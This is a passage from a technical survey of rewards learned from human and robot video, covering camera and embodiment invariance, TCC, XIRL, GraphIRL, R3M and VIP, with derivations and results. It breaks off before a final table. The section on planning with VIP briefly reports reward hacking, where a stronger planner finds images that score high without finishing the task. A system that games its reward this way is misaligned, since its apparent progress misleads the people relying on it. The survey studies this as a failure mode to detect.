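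In simulation, shifting the camera changed the three existing rewards by 43% to 60%, and turning it by 8° changed them by 41% to 55%. The reward from the researchers' own method, DiTaR, changed by 24% and 28% in the same two tests. On real-robot videos, DiTaR's reward changed by about 4% in both tests, while the others changed by 10% to 61%.

DiTaR uses language, rather than synchronized cameras, to separate the task from the rest of the picture. One encoder compresses a video clip while a text description of the task is available, so storing what the text already supplies has little benefit. A second encoder must recover the missing task information from the video. The reward compares changes in this encoder's output with a learned model of how the task unfolds. This reduces sensitivity to the camera only indirectly, which may be why turning the camera slightly still changes the reward by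 more than a quarter in simulation.

A change in the average reward does not always mislead a robot. If moving the camera adds the same amount to every run's total, the ranking of the runs stays the same. In one example from Li and colleagues, zooming in changed the average reward of a progress-prediction model called ReWiND by 42%, yet the reward still rose during the run. The robot might still learn from it if its camera stayed put. But using a fixed reward threshold to detect success, or comparing runs filmed by different cameras, could give wrong answers.

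*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, separately to each of four simulated tasks and compared its scores with true task progress, measured from 0 to 1. With ordinary fine-tuning on images, the average error on pushing a cube rose from 0.074 at familiar camera angles to 0.163 at the most distant ones. The error rose from 0.059 to 0.112 on inserting a peg, but hardly changed on picking up or stacking cubes. A reward that tolerates camera changes on one task may therefore fail to do so on another.

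Their remedy is to give the model the camera's position, whereas a TCN is trained to ignore it. For each patch of the image, they calculate the line from the camera through that patch into the scene. The model receives the line's direction d and its moment c × d, where c is the camera's position. These six numbers fix where the line lies in space.

With one camera on the cube-picking task, this information reduced the error by 27% at familiar angles, 14% at the most distant ones and 21% when the camera's field of view changed. The largest gain came at familiar angles, so the information seems to help interpret images in general, not just those from new positions. Using it requires a calibrated camera, which most existing footage of people lacks. Tu and colleagues have not yet established how sensitive the method is to calibration errors, and they did not train a robot with the resulting scores.

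Randomising the camera during training is simpler than training on synchronised views. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model trained with the gripper-mounted camera in random positions and a second view drawn from several alternatives. But randomising the camera doesn't help when the robot's arm hides the object from it.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested this separately by pairing videos of the same robot run, one showing enough to judge the task and the other hiding some or all of the decisive evidence. Of the 26 models that scored single views, 24 were worse at telling whether the robot was getting closer to or further from completing the task when they saw the poorer view. In one run, a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer. The general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the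 front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer.

None of the models could indicate that the view was insufficient. Liang and colleagues also used 22 views that showed nothing of the task. When comparing pairs of frames from these views, six of seven general-purpose models indicated progress in 55% to 99% of cases. A robot trained on such scores could earn reward while its camera showed nothing relevant. *Rewarding DINO* includes a way to estimate confidence in its predicted rewards for cases such as occlusion, but it was not part of this comparison.

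A second camera can supply the missing evidence if the model combines the views properly, but averaging separate scores may do harm. On the cube-picking task, Tu and colleagues found that the correlation for the original Robometer fell from 0.788 with its best camera alone to 0.434 when they averaged the scores from its best and worst cameras. When their adapted model processed two views together, its error was 41% to 69% lower than with averaged scores from ordinary fine-tuning. Most of this gain came from sharing information between the two images inside the network, and the camera geometry added 10% to 14%. Each result comes from a single training run.

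Liang and colleagues also found that extra views helped five models with a separate input for each camera, but didn't help a model that received all the views tiled into a single image. Across the seven models they checked, swapping the main camera changed the predicted direction of progress more often than rerunning the same input did. A test result may therefore not hold when the same cameras are arranged differently.

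## Aligning videos of different performers to ignore the body

The time-contrastive network could learn to ignore the camera because two phones filmed the same instant, so the researchers knew which images belonged together. A human hand and a robot gripper have to be filmed in separate pours, and the cup may be half full after four seconds in one video and after fifteen in the other. A person could mark the matching frames, as RLV (Reinforcement Learning with Videos) requires, but that becomes laborious with many performers. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for these labels by introducing temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), which trains the encoder on matches that the method finds itself.

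### A round trip between two videos

Take a frame from video A, find the frame of video B with the nearest embedding, and then find that frame's nearest neighbour back in A. If the encoder matches the two videos well, the trip ends at the frame where it started. A plain nearest neighbour is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives training no slope to follow, so TCC uses weighted averages instead. Let u_0, u_1, … be the embeddings of A's frames and v_0, v_1, … those of B's. Starting from frame t of A, the calculation has four steps:

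1. Weight each frame j of B by its closeness to u_t: α_j = exp(−‖u_t − v_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖u_t − v_k‖²). The soft match is the weighted average ṽ = Σ_j α_j · v_j.
2. Weight each frame k of A by its closeness to ṽ in the same way, which gives β_k.
3. Compute the expected return index, μ = Σ_k k · β_k.
4. Take the squared error, (μ − t)², as the loss.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with A = (0, 1, 2) and B = (0, 3), and the trip starts at frame 1 of A, counting from 0. The squared distances from that frame to B's two frames are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 and the soft match is about 0.14. This is closest to frame 0 of A, so the weights on A's three frames are 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. The expected return index is about 0.36 instead of 1, and the loss is about 0.40.

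The loss is high because B has no frame resembling the middle of A. If B had another frame at 1, the return index would be 0.80 and the loss only 0.04.

An encoder that gives every image the same embedding also has a nonzero loss. All its weights are equal, so every trip returns to the average index, which is 1 in this example. That is correct for the middle frame, but the first and last frames each have a loss of 1.

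The squared error depends only on the average return index. A trip that starts at frame 1 and returns half to frame 0 and half to frame 2 averages 1, so its error is zero. Dwibedi and colleagues prefer a version that divides the squared error by the variance σ² of the return index and adds a penalty, λ·log σ, for a spread-out return. They compared the versions on videos of people pouring, with 70 for training and 14 for validation. They measured alignment with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when matched frames come in the same order in both videos and −1 when the order is reversed. Tau was 0.61 with the plain squared error and 0.85 with the preferred version. XIRL nevertheless uses the plain squared error, according to the settings listed by Zakka and colleagues.

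In Dwibedi and colleagues' tests on pouring videos, TCC beat the single-video time-contrastive loss only when the encoders were trained from scratch, scoring 0.75 on Kendall's tau against 0.66. When both started from a network already trained to classify photographs, TCC scored 0.85 and the time-contrastive loss 0.87, and combining the two losses gave 0.88. All these videos show people, so the comparison barely tests how either loss handles a change of body.

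### What the loss does not check

The loss penalizes a trip that doesn't return to its starting frame, but not a wrong match in the other video. Suppose an encoder gives three successive frames of a hand the embeddings 0, 3 and 6, and the corresponding frames of a gripper 6, 3 and 0. The hand's first frame then matches the gripper's last frame, which matches the hand's first frame in return. The loss is almost zero, even though the encoder has matched the frames in reverse order.

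This reversal probably doesn't happen in practice because one network processes both videos and the same objects appear in them. A full container tends to produce similar features regardless of who filled it, so the correct matching is easier to learn than the reversed one, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee it. Kendall's tau would reveal a reversal, and Zakka and colleagues computed it to check their encoders.

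The TCC loss can also reach its minimum without making the encoder strictly invariant to the body. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for the hand and c for the gripper. Every squared distance between a hand frame and a gripper frame then grows by c². This multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out of the weights, so the loss stays the same. In a goal-distance reward, such a number acts like the constant shift from a moved camera, so it doesn't change the ranking of one robot's runs if they all last equally long.

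### Shared moments in the same order

TCC assumes that all the videos contain corresponding moments. For instance, every pouring video in Dwibedi and colleagues' set shows a hand touching the container, the liquid starting to flow, the liquid stopping and the container returning to the table. Matching these moments can provide a measure of progress only if they also come in the same order in each video.

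Sub-tasks that can be done in any order break the assumption about order. If two performers lay the fork and the knife in opposite orders, an encoder that mainly represents what is in the hand will match the fork frames with each other, and each trip will return to its starting frame. The loss is then low even though the encoder has matched an early moment in one video with a late moment in the other. An encoder that counts the items on the table would give a usable measure of progress, but its loss would be equally low, so training has no reason to favour it.

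Missing steps cause a different problem. A frame of a hand holding all five pens has no counterpart in the gripper's video. Training still has to match it to some frame there, so it pushes the encoder to pair two frames that don't correspond.

Pauses also cause problems. If frames 1 and 2 are identical, the encoder must give them the same embedding, so even with otherwise perfect matching, both trips return to 1.5, for a loss of 0.25 each. If the frames differ slightly, the encoder can lower the loss by encoding a moving shadow or some other irrelevant change, as a time-contrastive encoder can.

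Later alignment methods relax the assumption. *Joint Self-Supervised Video Alignment and Action Segmentation* (2025) adds a virtual frame to each video. The method can assign background and redundant frames to this virtual frame, and it leaves those frames out of the training losses. It also penalizes matching neighbouring frames of one video to widely separated frames of the other, which discourages scattered matches but still allows whole actions to occur in a different order.

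For tasks where order does matter, *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) builds order into the reward. Its method, ORCA, scores the probability that the learner matches the last frame of the video and has covered all the earlier frames in order. The learner can work at its own pace but can't skip a step. This would suit following a recipe better than laying a table, where ORCA would make the robot copy the demonstrator's arbitrary choice to place the fork before the knife.

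### How XIRL uses the alignment

Zakka and colleagues pool all performers' videos of a task without labelling who appears in each. Training draws pairs of videos from this pool, so it sometimes compares different bodies, which training with time-contrastive triplets never does.

The encoder is a standard image network, ResNet-18, already trained on photographs. For the sweeping task described below, training ran for 8,000 iterations on batches of four videos, with 40 frames from each, and took 25 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. The encoder is then frozen and used to compute the goal-distance reward. The averaged goal makes sense only if the videos' last frames show success, an assumption that *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) examines.

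Early in training, a robot spends most of its time in situations that don't appear in any successful demonstration. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the encoder to generalize to these situations.

### Sweeping with an unfamiliar body

Zakka and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, X-MAGICAL, to test the reward. In it, an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone at the top of a two-dimensional scene. The agent is a long, medium or short stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often move them one at a time.

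Simulated agents, rather than people, performed the 1,000 successful demonstrations collected for each body. They had learned the task from its true reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone. The average demonstration took 48 steps with the long stick, 60 with the medium stick, 82 with the short stick and 111 with the gripper.

In the main test, the researchers trained the encoder on videos of three of the four bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. They repeated this with each body left out in turn, using five random seeds each time, and measured success over 50 episodes. The gripper is probably the hardest case, because the encoder was trained only on videos of sticks. The medium stick is easier, because its length is between those of the two sticks in the training videos.

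The policy received the exact positions of the agent and the blocks, not the embedding, and the encoder supplied only the reward. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the reward than the one with the pouring robot.

The comparison included three other learned rewards:

- A single-view time-contrastive encoder with XIRL's goal-distance reward.
- LIFS, which pairs frames of different bodies by time, on the assumption that all of them work at the same rate.
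- A classifier trained to tell final frames from earlier ones, whose output probability served as the reward.

Zakka and colleagues published the results as learning curves and describe XIRL as generalizing to new bodies significantly better than the alternatives. In their account for Google, Zakka and Zeng say it was "roughly 2 to 4 times" more sample efficient, meaning that the agent needed roughly half to a quarter as much practice. This is the developers' own summary, and they apply it inconsistently. Their introduction applies the figure to new bodies, but the caption to their curves applies it to agents whose own body was in the demonstrations, and only to the short stick and the gripper, compared with "some of the baselines".

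Agents learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the time-contrastive reward even when the encoder had been trained on videos of the agent's body, so ignoring the body can't be the whole reason for XIRL's advantage. Another likely reason is how the two methods sampled the videos. Zakka and colleagues gave the time-contrastive encoder 20 consecutive frames at a time, less than a fifth of an average gripper demonstration. XIRL's 40 frames came from the whole video, so its encoder could compare the beginning of the task with the end.

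In both settings, learning from XIRL's reward took no more practice than learning from the true reward, and sometimes less. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, whereas XIRL's can also rise as a block approaches it.

Zakka and Zeng also say that the reward becomes more invariant as the videos show more kinds of body. That is plausible, but the held-out tests always used three training bodies, so they don't show how the result changes with the number of bodies. The benchmark doesn't test invariance to the camera, because the encoder always sees the scene from directly above. The benchmark also has no depth and no human hands.

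### From human videos to a simulated arm

In a second experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder on real videos of people pushing an object and used its reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck to a target. For comparison, they trained another encoder on five simulated runs in which a person controlled the arm remotely.

Zakka and colleagues found that the reward from human videos could speed up learning compared with RLV or with the task's own sparse reward. Zakka and Zeng report that the arm reached 80% of total performance roughly 85% faster than with RLV. However, Zakka and colleagues took RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm, so some of the gap could come from that difference.

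A later version of the test gave a much weaker result. In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) moved the target between episodes and removed the task's own reward, which they say the earlier experiment had used. The arm succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with XIRL's reward alone and 0.5% with the time-contrastive encoder's reward alone, compared with 61% with the task's own reward. XIRL's original result therefore shows that a reward learned from human video can help an arm learn to reach a fixed target, but not that it can replace the task's own reward.

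Zakka and colleagues came closest to real tools with X-REAL, a set of 93 videos of nine hands and tools moving pens between cups. They trained an encoder on all nine and plotted the encoder's reward for validation videos of a grabber and a bare hand. When the hand left the pens in the first cup, the final reward was about half that of a complete transfer.

This result is encouraging because the encoder detected a difference in the objects' state despite large changes in the performer. But the training videos included both bodies, and the published examples are two successes and two failures. No robot learned from this reward, and Zakka and colleagues state that they had not yet trained a policy on a real robot in any experiment.

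### Replacing pixels with positions

An encoder trained to align videos of different bodies can still be sensitive to other changes in the picture. Kumar and colleagues tested this by making a version of X-MAGICAL that varies the blocks' colours, shapes, sizes and orientations. They trained the rewards in the original version and used them to train a held-out body in the varied one. With XIRL's reward, the gripper succeeded in 35% of episodes and the long stick in 56%.

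Their own method, GraphIRL, raised these figures to 58% and 99%. It removes appearance before training. A detector draws a box around each object in a frame, and the method keeps only the boxes' corners and the distances between their centres. A small network processes each object on its own and in combination with every other object, then averages the results into an embedding of 128 numbers. Like XIRL, GraphIRL trains with TCC and bases the reward on the distance to an average goal.

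When trained on the varied version and tested on the original, GraphIRL did best on three of the four bodies. When the blocks looked the same in training and testing, it performed about as well as XIRL, and both did much better than the time-contrastive encoder and LIFS. This result supports XIRL's original finding because a different group obtained it, though they used XIRL's published settings.

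Kumar and colleagues then collected videos of people reaching for a marker, pushing an object, and putting an object in a box. They trained policies for an xArm robot in simulation and transferred them to a real arm. The detector, trained on YouTube videos, found hands and objects in the human footage.

| Successes on the real arm, out of 15 | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
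| Reach | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Push | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Peg in box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL was clearly better than XIRL on all three tasks. On pushing with the real arm, it beat the hand-written reward by only two attempts, too few to show which is better. The simulation gives stronger evidence. Averaged over five seeds, the success rates there were 83% for GraphIRL, 51% for the hand-written reward and 19% for XIRL. XIRL's encoder learned from footage of human hands and then scored images from a simulator. Kumar and colleagues found that it gave low rewards even to successful episodes, because the simulator's images lay far from the human goal in the embedding.

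The relations between objects mattered as well as the boxes. When the researchers swapped the part of the network that compares objects for one that takes all the boxes as a single list, success on pushing fell from 80% to 61%. Using only a quarter of the videos (49) lowered success from 80% to 67%.

GraphIRL tolerates changes in appearance but depends on object detection. If the detector misses the peg behind the hand or labels a shadow as an object, the embedding is wrong even if training went well. The experiments only partly tested this risk. Kumar and colleagues used the detector on the human videos, but during RL they took the objects' positions directly from the simulator, and the policies they ran on the real arm were already trained and no longer needed a reward. Training on a real robot would require detecting the objects at every step.

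Boxes also discard information that some tasks need. A cup has the same box whether it is empty or full, so GraphIRL in this form couldn't reward pouring unless the detector also found the liquid. It is better suited to tasks whose success depends on the positions of objects.

### Using alignment to train policies

Recent work uses the same kind of alignment to train policies instead of rewards. *BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) pairs clips of people with clips of a robot doing the same task and trains a model on the pairs. The model predicts future video and robot actions, and it learns partly by predicting the robot's video from the matching human clip.

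Their encoder uses GTCC, a later version of TCC that addresses two of the weaknesses above. When a frame has several plausible matches, for instance because the task repeats, GTCC keeps them separate instead of averaging them into a point that resembles none of them. A second output estimates whether a frame has any counterpart, so irrelevant footage counts for less. The encoder also looks at several preceding frames, which helps when a single frame is ambiguous. After training, dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the human clip to best match the robot's.

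Liu and Song checked the matches against hand-labelled phases of two tasks, which measures alignment between bodies more directly than XIRL's learning curves do. In one task, people repeatedly put objects into a container about twice as fast as the robot. In the other, they placed a cup on a saucer 3.4 times as fast. The human clips were filmed either in the robot's setting or in new ones.

| Matched frames in the same phase (%) | Container, same setting | Container, new setting | Saucer, same setting | Saucer, new setting |
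|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTCC with time warping | 69.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| GTCC without time warping | 61.8 | 24.7 | 61.9 | 70.8 |
| General-purpose image features with time warping | 39.4 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 22.1 |
| Relative position in the video | 34.9 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |

Alignment training helped, since general-purpose features from DINOv3, a large pre-trained image network, did much worse with the same time warping. But even the best version in the table put 28% to 42% of the frames in the wrong phase. Time warping made a large difference for the container task in new settings, but a goal-distance reward can't use it, because time warping needs a sequence of frames and the reward scores only the robot's current image.

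Adding the absolute position of the hand or gripper raised the figures for the saucer task to 79% and 77%, but lowered those for the container task to 44% and 55%. According to Liu and Song, this information helps when people and robots move through space in similar ways. Ignoring the body's position completely can therefore discard useful information, but relying on it can make results worse when the movements differ.

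Liu and Song tested BATCH on a real robot with objects, backgrounds and scenes that appeared in the human videos but not in the robot's training data. Averaged over the two tasks, it performed 45% better than a policy trained on both human and robot data without the step that predicts robot video from human video, and 138% better than a policy trained only on robot data. Pairing the clips at random lowered performance on both tasks, so the alignment contributed to the result. Liu and Song warn that BATCH may struggle when people and robots use very different strategies or do things in a different order.

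BATCH also needs recordings of the robot doing the task, 90 for the container and 270 for the saucer, so it doesn't show that alignment transfers to an unfamiliar robot. XIRL is meant to work without such recordings, by training a reward that works for a body that doesn't appear in the training videos.

Complete invariance suits rewards better than policies. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) explains that if an encoder produces the same embedding for a person and a robot facing the same object, a shared network that turns embeddings into actions has to give both the same action. This fails when their natural movements differ widely, so the paper uses separate weights for each body. A reward avoids the problem because it doesn't specify the actions. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) avoids both RL and paired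 data by reducing human and robot movement to sparse two-dimensional tracks. It uses the tracks to generate a video of the robot doing the task and converts the video into actions.

Work on rewards has also continued, often without aligning videos. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) presents XIPER, in which a network translates the learner's images into the visual style of the expert's videos. The reward is the likelihood that a video-prediction model assigns to the translated images. XIPER addresses differences in colour, in body shape, and between simulation and reality. With expert videos only from simulation, it gave meaningful rewards on recordings of a real robot, but scoring recordings is easier than training a robot with the scores.

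*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) trains a real robot. Its model learns from first-person videos how points on an object should move next, and the robot earns reward according to that prediction. The robot improved at its task with 10 demonstrations and an hour of practice. Like GraphIRL, this method focuses on what happens to the objects, so it relies less on an encoder learning to ignore the hand.

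## Using an encoder already trained on everyday human video

XIRL and GraphIRL learn from videos of the task that the robot has to perform, so every new task requires new videos and another round of training. In 2022, researchers tried to avoid this by training a single encoder on a large collection of everyday human video, freezing it, and applying it to tasks, rooms and robots that do not appear in the footage. If such an encoder gives a usable reward, someone teaching a robot a new task has to supply only a picture of the desired result.

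R3M and VIP are both ResNet-50 encoders trained on the same human video, but with different losses. R3M was designed to help a policy interpret camera images, and VIP was designed to do that and also to provide a reward through the distances between its embeddings.

### What the footage contains

Both encoders learned from Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint during daily life. It contains more than 3,500 hours of people cooking, socializing and assembling objects in over 70 locations worldwide (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022, *R3M*). Each clip comes with a sentence describing what the person is doing. R3M learned from about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each, or 4.3 million frames in all. Ma and colleagues trained VIP on the same clips but ignored the sentences.

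No robot appears in these clips, and training never matches different bodies doing the same task or two views of the same moment, so any invariance to body or camera is a by-product. If a hand and a gripper get similar embeddings after moving a cup to the same place, it is because the cup and its surroundings look alike. The camera wearer's head also moves during a task, so the encoder can partly distinguish early frames from late ones by where the person is looking, a cue that a fixed robot camera doesn't provide.

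Both losses partly work against invariance, because they use frames from other videos as negatives and push them away from the current video. If two people in different kitchens each put an apple on a plate, pushing the embeddings of the two final frames apart lowers the loss, but those embeddings should be close together for a reward that ignores the performer and the place. The harm is probably small in such a varied collection, because two randomly chosen clips rarely show the same task.

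### How R3M orders frames and matches them to words

R3M's loss has three parts. The time-contrastive part takes three frames i, j and k from one clip, in that order, and a frame x from another clip. The similarity S of two frames is minus the distance between their embeddings. The loss is

L_time = −log [ e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,x)) ].

Suppose the similarities are −1 for the nearer frame j, −2 for the later frame k and −4 for the frame from the other clip. The three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so the fraction is 0.705 and the loss is about 0.35. If training moves frame k from distance 2 to 3, the loss falls to 0.17. The triplet loss of the time-contrastive network is zero once the gap exceeds the margin, but this loss keeps falling slightly as the frames move further apart.

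The language part trains a second network alongside the encoder. This network takes the embeddings of the clip's first frame and a later frame, along with the sentence, and scores how well the change between the frames completes what the sentence describes. Training raises the score for later frames relative to earlier ones, and for the clip that matches the sentence relative to other clips. For the network to score "put the apple on the plate" correctly, the encoder has to represent the apple and the plate.

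The last part penalizes large values in the embedding, which pushes many of them toward zero. Its weight is 0.00001, compared with 1 for each of the other parts. Nair and colleagues expected a compact embedding to help a cloned policy when it drifts into situations that its few demonstrations don't cover.

The time-contrastive part of the loss, as Nair and colleagues write it, measures both distances from the earliest frame. A goal-based reward instead needs the distance to the last frame to fall as the task progresses. If an encoder places three frames on a line at 0, 1 and 2, their distances to the last frame are 2, 1 and 0, as the reward requires. Another encoder might place them at 0, −1 and 2. The distances from the first frame are the same, and so is the loss if the frame from the other clip is equally far from the first frame in both cases, but the distances to the last frame are now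 2, 3 and 0. With the second encoder, a robot rewarded for approaching the goal would lose reward for taking the correct first step.

### R3M as a policy's input

Nair and colleagues tested R3M by freezing it and training policies on its embeddings with behavioural cloning. The policies also received the robot's joint or gripper readings. They used 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, hammering a nail and turning a pen in a robotic hand, with three camera views and three sizes of demonstration set for each task.

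Policies using R3M succeeded in 62% of attempts on average, more than 20 percentage points above policies that learned to interpret images from scratch. R3M also beat two widely used encoders by more than 10 points: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and a version of MoCo, which learned from unlabelled photographs. R3M was the best encoder on 11 of the 12 tasks.

Language contributed most to this result. Removing the language part of the loss lowered the average from 62.4% to 53.2%, while removing the sparsity penalty lowered it to 59.4% and removing random cropping of the images lowered it to 60.4%. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Nair and colleagues also separated the effect of the footage from that of the loss. MoCo reached 34% when trained on photographs and 42% when trained on the Ego4D frames, and R3M reached 53%, so both the human video and the way R3M learned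 from it helped.

The researchers then took a real arm into a graduate student's apartment and gave it 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks. It succeeded in 56% of attempts with R3M and 24% with CLIP. The results were close for closing a drawer (80% with R3M and 70% with CLIP), but the arm put lettuce in a pan (60%) and folded a towel (40%) only with R3M. R3M's lowest success rate was 30%, for putting a face mask in a drawer.

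In all these experiments, the robot learned what to do from the demonstrations, and R3M only supplied a description of the scene. Nair and colleagues left using R3M as a reward to future work, suggesting that the reward could come from either the embeddings or the network that scores frames against a sentence. They also warned that a good encoder for imitation might not be a good one for RL.

### How VIP derives a distance from goal-reaching

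VIP starts from the idea that people in videos usually act with some purpose. Ma and colleagues treat a clip as a person's attempt to reach the situation in its last frame, g. Each earlier frame o gets a reward r of −1 and the goal frame gets 0, so the best behaviour reaches the goal in as few steps as possible. In principle, RL could find the policy that maximizes this reward while staying close to what people do in the videos, but it would need the person's actions, which the videos don't record.

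Ma and colleagues get around this with Fenchel duality, a technique from convex optimization that replaces one optimization problem with a related one. The new problem searches for a value function V, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come from a given frame, instead of a policy. If each action has only one possible outcome, the problem becomes

max over φ, min over V, of (1 − γ)·E[V(o_0)] + log E[exp(r + γ·V(o′) − V(o))].

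Here E is an average over the training clips, o_0 is a clip's first frame, and o and o′ are two successive frames. V also depends on the goal. The formula contains no actions, so it can be computed from video alone.

The next step is to assume that the best V has already been found and to choose the encoder that maximizes the expression. This is the same as minimizing its negative,

−(1 − γ)·E[V(o_0)] − log E[exp(r + γ·V(o′) − V(o))].

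Ma and colleagues then set V(o) equal to −d, where d is the distance between the embeddings of o and g. This removes the need for a separate value network. With d′ for the next frame's distance and r = −1 away from the goal, the exponent becomes d − 1 − γ·d′. Finally, they use Jensen's inequality, which implies that −log E[X] is at most log E[1/X] for any positive X. This replaces the second term with an upper bound, which they found numerically more stable, and gives the training loss

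L = (1 − γ)·E[d_0] + log E[exp(1 + γ·d′ − d)].

The signs in VIP's final loss are worth checking before implementing it, because the paper prints the exponent with the signs of both distances reversed, as 1 + d − γ·d′. The derivation gives 1 + γ·d′ − d, which also appears in the pseudocode in the paper's appendix and in the later paper on LIV, a version of VIP that accepts written goals.

The error would ruin the training. Suppose two successive frames are both at distance D from the goal, and γ is 0.98, as in VIP. With the correct signs, the exponent is 1 − 0.02·D, so the second term falls as D grows and balances the first term, which rises. With the printed signs, the exponent is 1 + 0.02·D and both terms rise with D, so the encoder could minimize them by giving every image the same embedding.

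### Why the distance should fall smoothly

The first term of the loss pulls the first and last frames of a clip together, although they are the furthest apart in time, while R3M's time-contrastive part pushes them apart. Pulling them together makes sense in terms of value, because the encoder should represent the goal as reachable from the start. Ma and colleagues argue that it also links the beginning of a task with its end, which comparisons between neighbouring frames can't do.

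The second term spaces out the frames in between. For the best possible value function, each frame's distance d equals 1 + γ·d′, where d′ is the next frame's distance. Counting back from the goal, the distances are 0, 1, 1.98 and 2.94, so a person who works steadily gets closer by nearly the same amount at each step. The exponent 1 + γ·d′ − d is then 0, so its exponential is 1. If a frame at 1.98 is followed by another at 1.98, the exponential is 2.6. If the next frame is back at 2.94, the exponential is 6.7. The loss averages these exponentials before taking the logarithm, so one bad step can outweigh several good ones, and training gives the most weight to the worst steps.

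Real embeddings don't have to match these distances exactly, so a distance of 3 doesn't mean that the robot has three steps left. An encoder can lower the second term by spreading all the frames further apart, although the first term and a small regularization penalty limit this spread.

The ideal distances also flatten out far from the goal. With γ = 0.98 they cannot exceed 50, and the first step of a 150-frame clip shortens the distance by only about 0.05, compared with 1 for the last step. A robot learning a long task could therefore receive little reward for early progress.

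Ma and colleagues prove that the distance falls at every step along an optimal path if the distance matches the optimal value function. But people pause, fumble and take detours, and VIP treats these as moving closer to the last frame. Like a time-contrastive network, it therefore learns about elapsed time and can only approximate task progress.

The choice of goals adds to this problem. During training, the last frame of each randomly chosen stretch of a clip serves as the goal for that stretch. This provides many goals, but most show an arbitrary moment, such as a hand halfway to a cupboard, instead of a finished task.

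To compare VIP's loss with the time-contrastive loss, Ma and colleagues trained small two-dimensional encoders on 100 simulated demonstrations of a robot opening a sliding door. They used R3M's code for the time-contrastive version. On a new demonstration, VIP's distance to the goal fell smoothly, whereas the time-contrastive distance had many local minima. A robot can get stuck in a local minimum because every small movement away from it lowers the reward.

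### Planning with the reward

Ma and colleagues tested the reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three cameras. A planner tried out sequences of actions and used the distance-reduction reward to choose among them by how close they brought the camera image to a goal image from a robot demonstration. It tested the sequences in the simulator itself, so its predictions of their outcomes were exact. Failures therefore came from the reward or from too little search, not from wrong predictions.

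With VIP's reward, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks. In the harder version, where the arm started above the stove instead of near the object, the planner made more than trivial progress only with VIP's reward. It did much worse with rewards from R3M, CLIP and networks trained on photographs.

When the researchers let the planner try more sequences at each step, VIP's success rate rose to about 44%, while R3M and the ordinary photograph network often did worse than before. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, or collecting high reward without doing the task. A planner with more candidates is more likely to find an image that the encoder wrongly places near the goal. Measurements of the scene support this explanation. With VIP, both the robot and the object moved closer to their positions in the goal image, whereas several other encoders led the robot further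 from its goal pose.

Such a decline is a warning sign for any learned reward, because more search should help if high scores mean real progress. A designer who tests a reward only with a weak planner may never discover the images that a stronger planner would exploit.

The Ego4D footage doesn't explain VIP's advantage. Ma and colleagues also trained MoCo and a masked autoencoder (a network that learns to fill in missing parts of images) on Ego4D, and neither gave a good reward. The masked autoencoder improved with more search, but its success rate stayed far below VIP's.

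An encoder trained with a simpler value-based loss beat all the earlier encoders when the arm started near the object, but did far worse than VIP from the harder starting position. The simpler loss used the same pairs of successive frames as VIP but squared the error in r + γ·V(o′) − V(o), and it had no term pulling the first and last frames together. Ma and colleagues plausibly credit that term for VIP's advantage, but the simpler loss also treats errors between neighbouring frames differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate that term's effect.

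The encoders ranked differently when the researchers used them as inputs to policies trained by behavior cloning. Policies with R3M succeeded in 55.9% of attempts and those with VIP in 53.6%, although R3M was a much worse reward. The simpler value-based encoder reached 51.5%, MoCo 45.0% and CLIP 44.3%. A policy can learn which parts of an embedding to use and which to ignore, but a reward based on embedding distance uses all of them as they are. How well an encoder works with cloned policies is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a reward.

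### Learning by trial and error

In an online RL experiment, the robot learned from its own attempts in the same simulated kitchen. With VIP supplying both the reward and the policy's representation of the scene, the robot reached an overall success rate of 40%, well above its rates with the other encoders. Each encoder filled both roles, so its result could reflect either the reward or the representation.

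To test the reward separately, Ma and colleagues kept VIP as the policy's input but replaced its reward with the true reward for completing the task. The robot then solved none of the tasks. It also failed with the true reward when given the simulation's exact state instead of images. In these tasks, it needed a reward that changed as it worked toward the goal, and VIP provided one.

VIP's reward also correlated with a reward that engineers had written by hand for these tasks. The correlation was high for at least one of the three cameras on 8 of the 12 tasks, with an R² of up to 0.95. No camera gave a high correlation on the other four, and a user would have to know which camera to choose. The hand-written reward also includes the pose of the robot's arm, so a reward can correlate with it partly by tracking the arm, which a reward learned from human video is supposed to ignore.

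### Twenty demonstrations on a real robot

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary behavioural cloning with reward-weighted regression on a real robot arm. They collected 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and used 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts for a fourth, closing a drawer. The table shows success rates over 10 attempts.

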